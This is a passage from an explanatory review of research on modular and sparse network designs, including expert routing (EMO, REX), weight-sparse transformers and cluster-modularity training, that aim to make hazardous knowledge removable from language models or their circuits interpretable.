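These results show that a few experts are enough for a subject, but not that deleting them would remove the model's knowledge of it. If a developer deleted the 32 experts that EMO uses for medicine, the model might still answer many medical questions using the other 96, the attention layers and the one expert that processes every token. Wang and colleagues suggest switching off experts for risky subjects as a possible future use. But documents on dangerous and ordinary biology might well share a pool of experts, in which case the model would have no separate experts for the dangerous part.

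### Moving knowledge after pretraining

Most developers already have a trained model and can't afford to start again. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, therefore tried to move hazardous knowledge into new experts after pretraining. Their method, REX, has four main steps:

1. Find the experts that hazardous text uses more often than general text does, and copy them. The copies become the removable experts, and the originals keep working at reduced strength.
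2. Continue training, with hazardous text changing only the removable experts and general text changing only the original ones. The router learns from both.
3. Penalise the router when it sends hazardous text to the original experts or general text to the removable ones.
4. Delete the removable experts and use a light round of RMU to suppress what is left.

The first step had to balance two problems. The original experts competed with the copies for hazardous text if left at full strength, but setting them to zero badly damaged the model's general ability. So the experts used most for hazardous text also contributed to general ability.

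In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, deleting the new experts lowered accuracy on hazardous biology questions by 48.4 points and changed the MMLU score by less than 3 points. The method still needed RMU at the end, which shows that some hazardous knowledge had remained outside those experts. Part of it may be in the attention layers and other shared weights, which the method freezes while it moves knowledge between experts.

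Jin and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on 250 million tokens of ordinary training data. Accuracy on hazardous biology rose from 44.1% to 78.3% for the model treated with RMU alone, close to the original model's 83.2%. With REX, it rose from 32.4% to 42.8%. Unlike RMU alone, REX puts the removable experts back before fine-tuning and deletes them again afterwards, so they can absorb hazardous knowledge that returns. This helps a developer who wants to keep training a model before releasing it. Someone who downloads the public version would not have those experts, so the result is little evidence of how well that version resists deliberate retraining on hazardous text.

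### Networks with very few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, limited the network's connections instead of separating subjects. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the others to zero. They gradually kept fewer, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. This limit is much stricter than the penalty on connections that made evolved networks more modular. A neuron with only a few connections can't easily spread one concept over many places.

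The models learned Python, and the researchers tested them on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well with every other part of the model fixed at its average activation. The circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model with the same overall loss. Removing a circuit from the full model severely damaged performance on its task.

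The circuit for quotation marks is small enough to describe completely. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to predict the matching closing mark. But the circuit's main parts have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this task uses only nine of them. The others may serve other tasks, so it may not be possible to remove even this circuit without affecting those tasks.

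Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It gives each opening bracket a value and averages that value over all the tokens so far. For example, if each bracket's value is 1, a nested list with two opening brackets in 40 tokens gives an average of 0.05, the same as a flat list with one opening bracket in 20 tokens. Gao and colleagues therefore correctly predicted that the model would make mistakes on long nested lists. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistakes, so the sparse circuit may resemble the one they use.

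Among models with the same number of parameters, sparser ones had smaller circuits but predicted text less well. Making the models wider improved this trade-off. The main obstacle is that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of equal ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to match the strongest ordinary ones. A year later, Barez and colleagues still say it is difficult to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

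Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with small networks translating between the two models' activations. When the researchers changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A second example, involving colons at the ends of lines, worked less well.

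A sparse network's remaining weights are easier to interpret, but most still lack a simple description. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed one weight at a time and had a language model write a rule for when that weight matters. A rule passed if it applied to no more than half of the text and restoring the weight only there repaired at least 75% of the damage. On new text, 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models had rules that reliably passed, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models.

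### Separate clusters that don't specialise

Training can also reward a network directly for dividing its neurons into groups with few connections between them. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, measured this as

C = (sum of squared weights inside clusters) / (sum of all squared weights).

A matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) can be split into two clusters, one with the first input and first output, and the other with the second input and second output. The weights inside the clusters are the two 3s. Their squares add up to 18, and the squares of all four weights add up to 20, so C = 18/20 = 0.9. For random weights and two equal clusters, C would be about 0.5. An ordinary image classifier reached only 0.6, even after an algorithm searched for good clusters.

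The researchers then divided the neurons arbitrarily into equal clusters and rewarded a high C during training. This made the clusters more separate, and in an image classifier it also led to smaller circuits, but it didn't make the clusters more specialised. Some clusters in the image classifier were necessary and sufficient for recognising one class, such as trucks, but clusters in the ordinary network, trained without the reward, specialised too. In GPT-2 and Pythia, a single cluster usually couldn't make the right prediction by itself. In a version of Gemma trained on chemistry, the clusters hardly specialised by type of problem, and the ordinary model performed better.

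The reward affects where the connections run, not what each group learns, so two unlinked groups could each do half of every task. Golechha and colleagues also applied C to single weight matrices, so information from different clusters could mix again in later layers.

### Who draws the boundary?

The designs differ in what decides where one part ends and another begins, and in what the separation costs.

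| Design | What sets the boundary | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Labels for the subject | A training run for each version |
| SGTM | Labels for the subject | 5–6% more computation, and a full model that is worse at the subject |
| GRAM | Labels for several subjects | Up to 10% more active MLP weights |
| EMO | Which tokens share a document | Slightly lower scores on most tests |
| REX | Labels for hazardous text | Further training and a final round of unlearning |
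| Weight-sparse training | A limit on the number of connections | 100 to 1,000 times as much computation |
| Rewarding separate clusters | An arbitrary division of the neurons | Weaker performance in some models, with no gain in specialisation |

Removal has worked best where people chose the subject and labelled the text, but they have to decide before pretraining what a future user might misuse. With REX, they can decide after pretraining, but by then some of the knowledge has already spread to weights that REX can't move.

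A good label still doesn't settle where shared knowledge should go. Take the earlier example in which code and word problems use four neurons each and share two of them, and suppose a developer wants to make code removable. There are three places for the shared neurons:

- In the removable part. Deleting code then also damages word problems.
- In the permanent part. Word problems survive, but anyone who wants to restore code has to retrain only the other two neurons.
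- In both parts. The network then needs eight neurons instead of six. Word problems survive, but the permanent copy still makes code easier to relearn.

None of these choices both preserves the model's ability to solve word problems and forces it to relearn code from scratch. More accurate labels would not help, because both subjects depend on the shared neurons.

The Wikipedia experiment shows the same conflict in a trained model. SGTM offered a better trade-off than either filter, but the model still lost some knowledge of medicine, chemistry and the environment along with the biology. Cloud and colleagues expect gradient routing to do no better, since removing one capability may necessarily harm others that depend on it. Roland and colleagues likewise accept that a dangerous capability may be impossible to separate cleanly from a useful one when the two overlap heavily.
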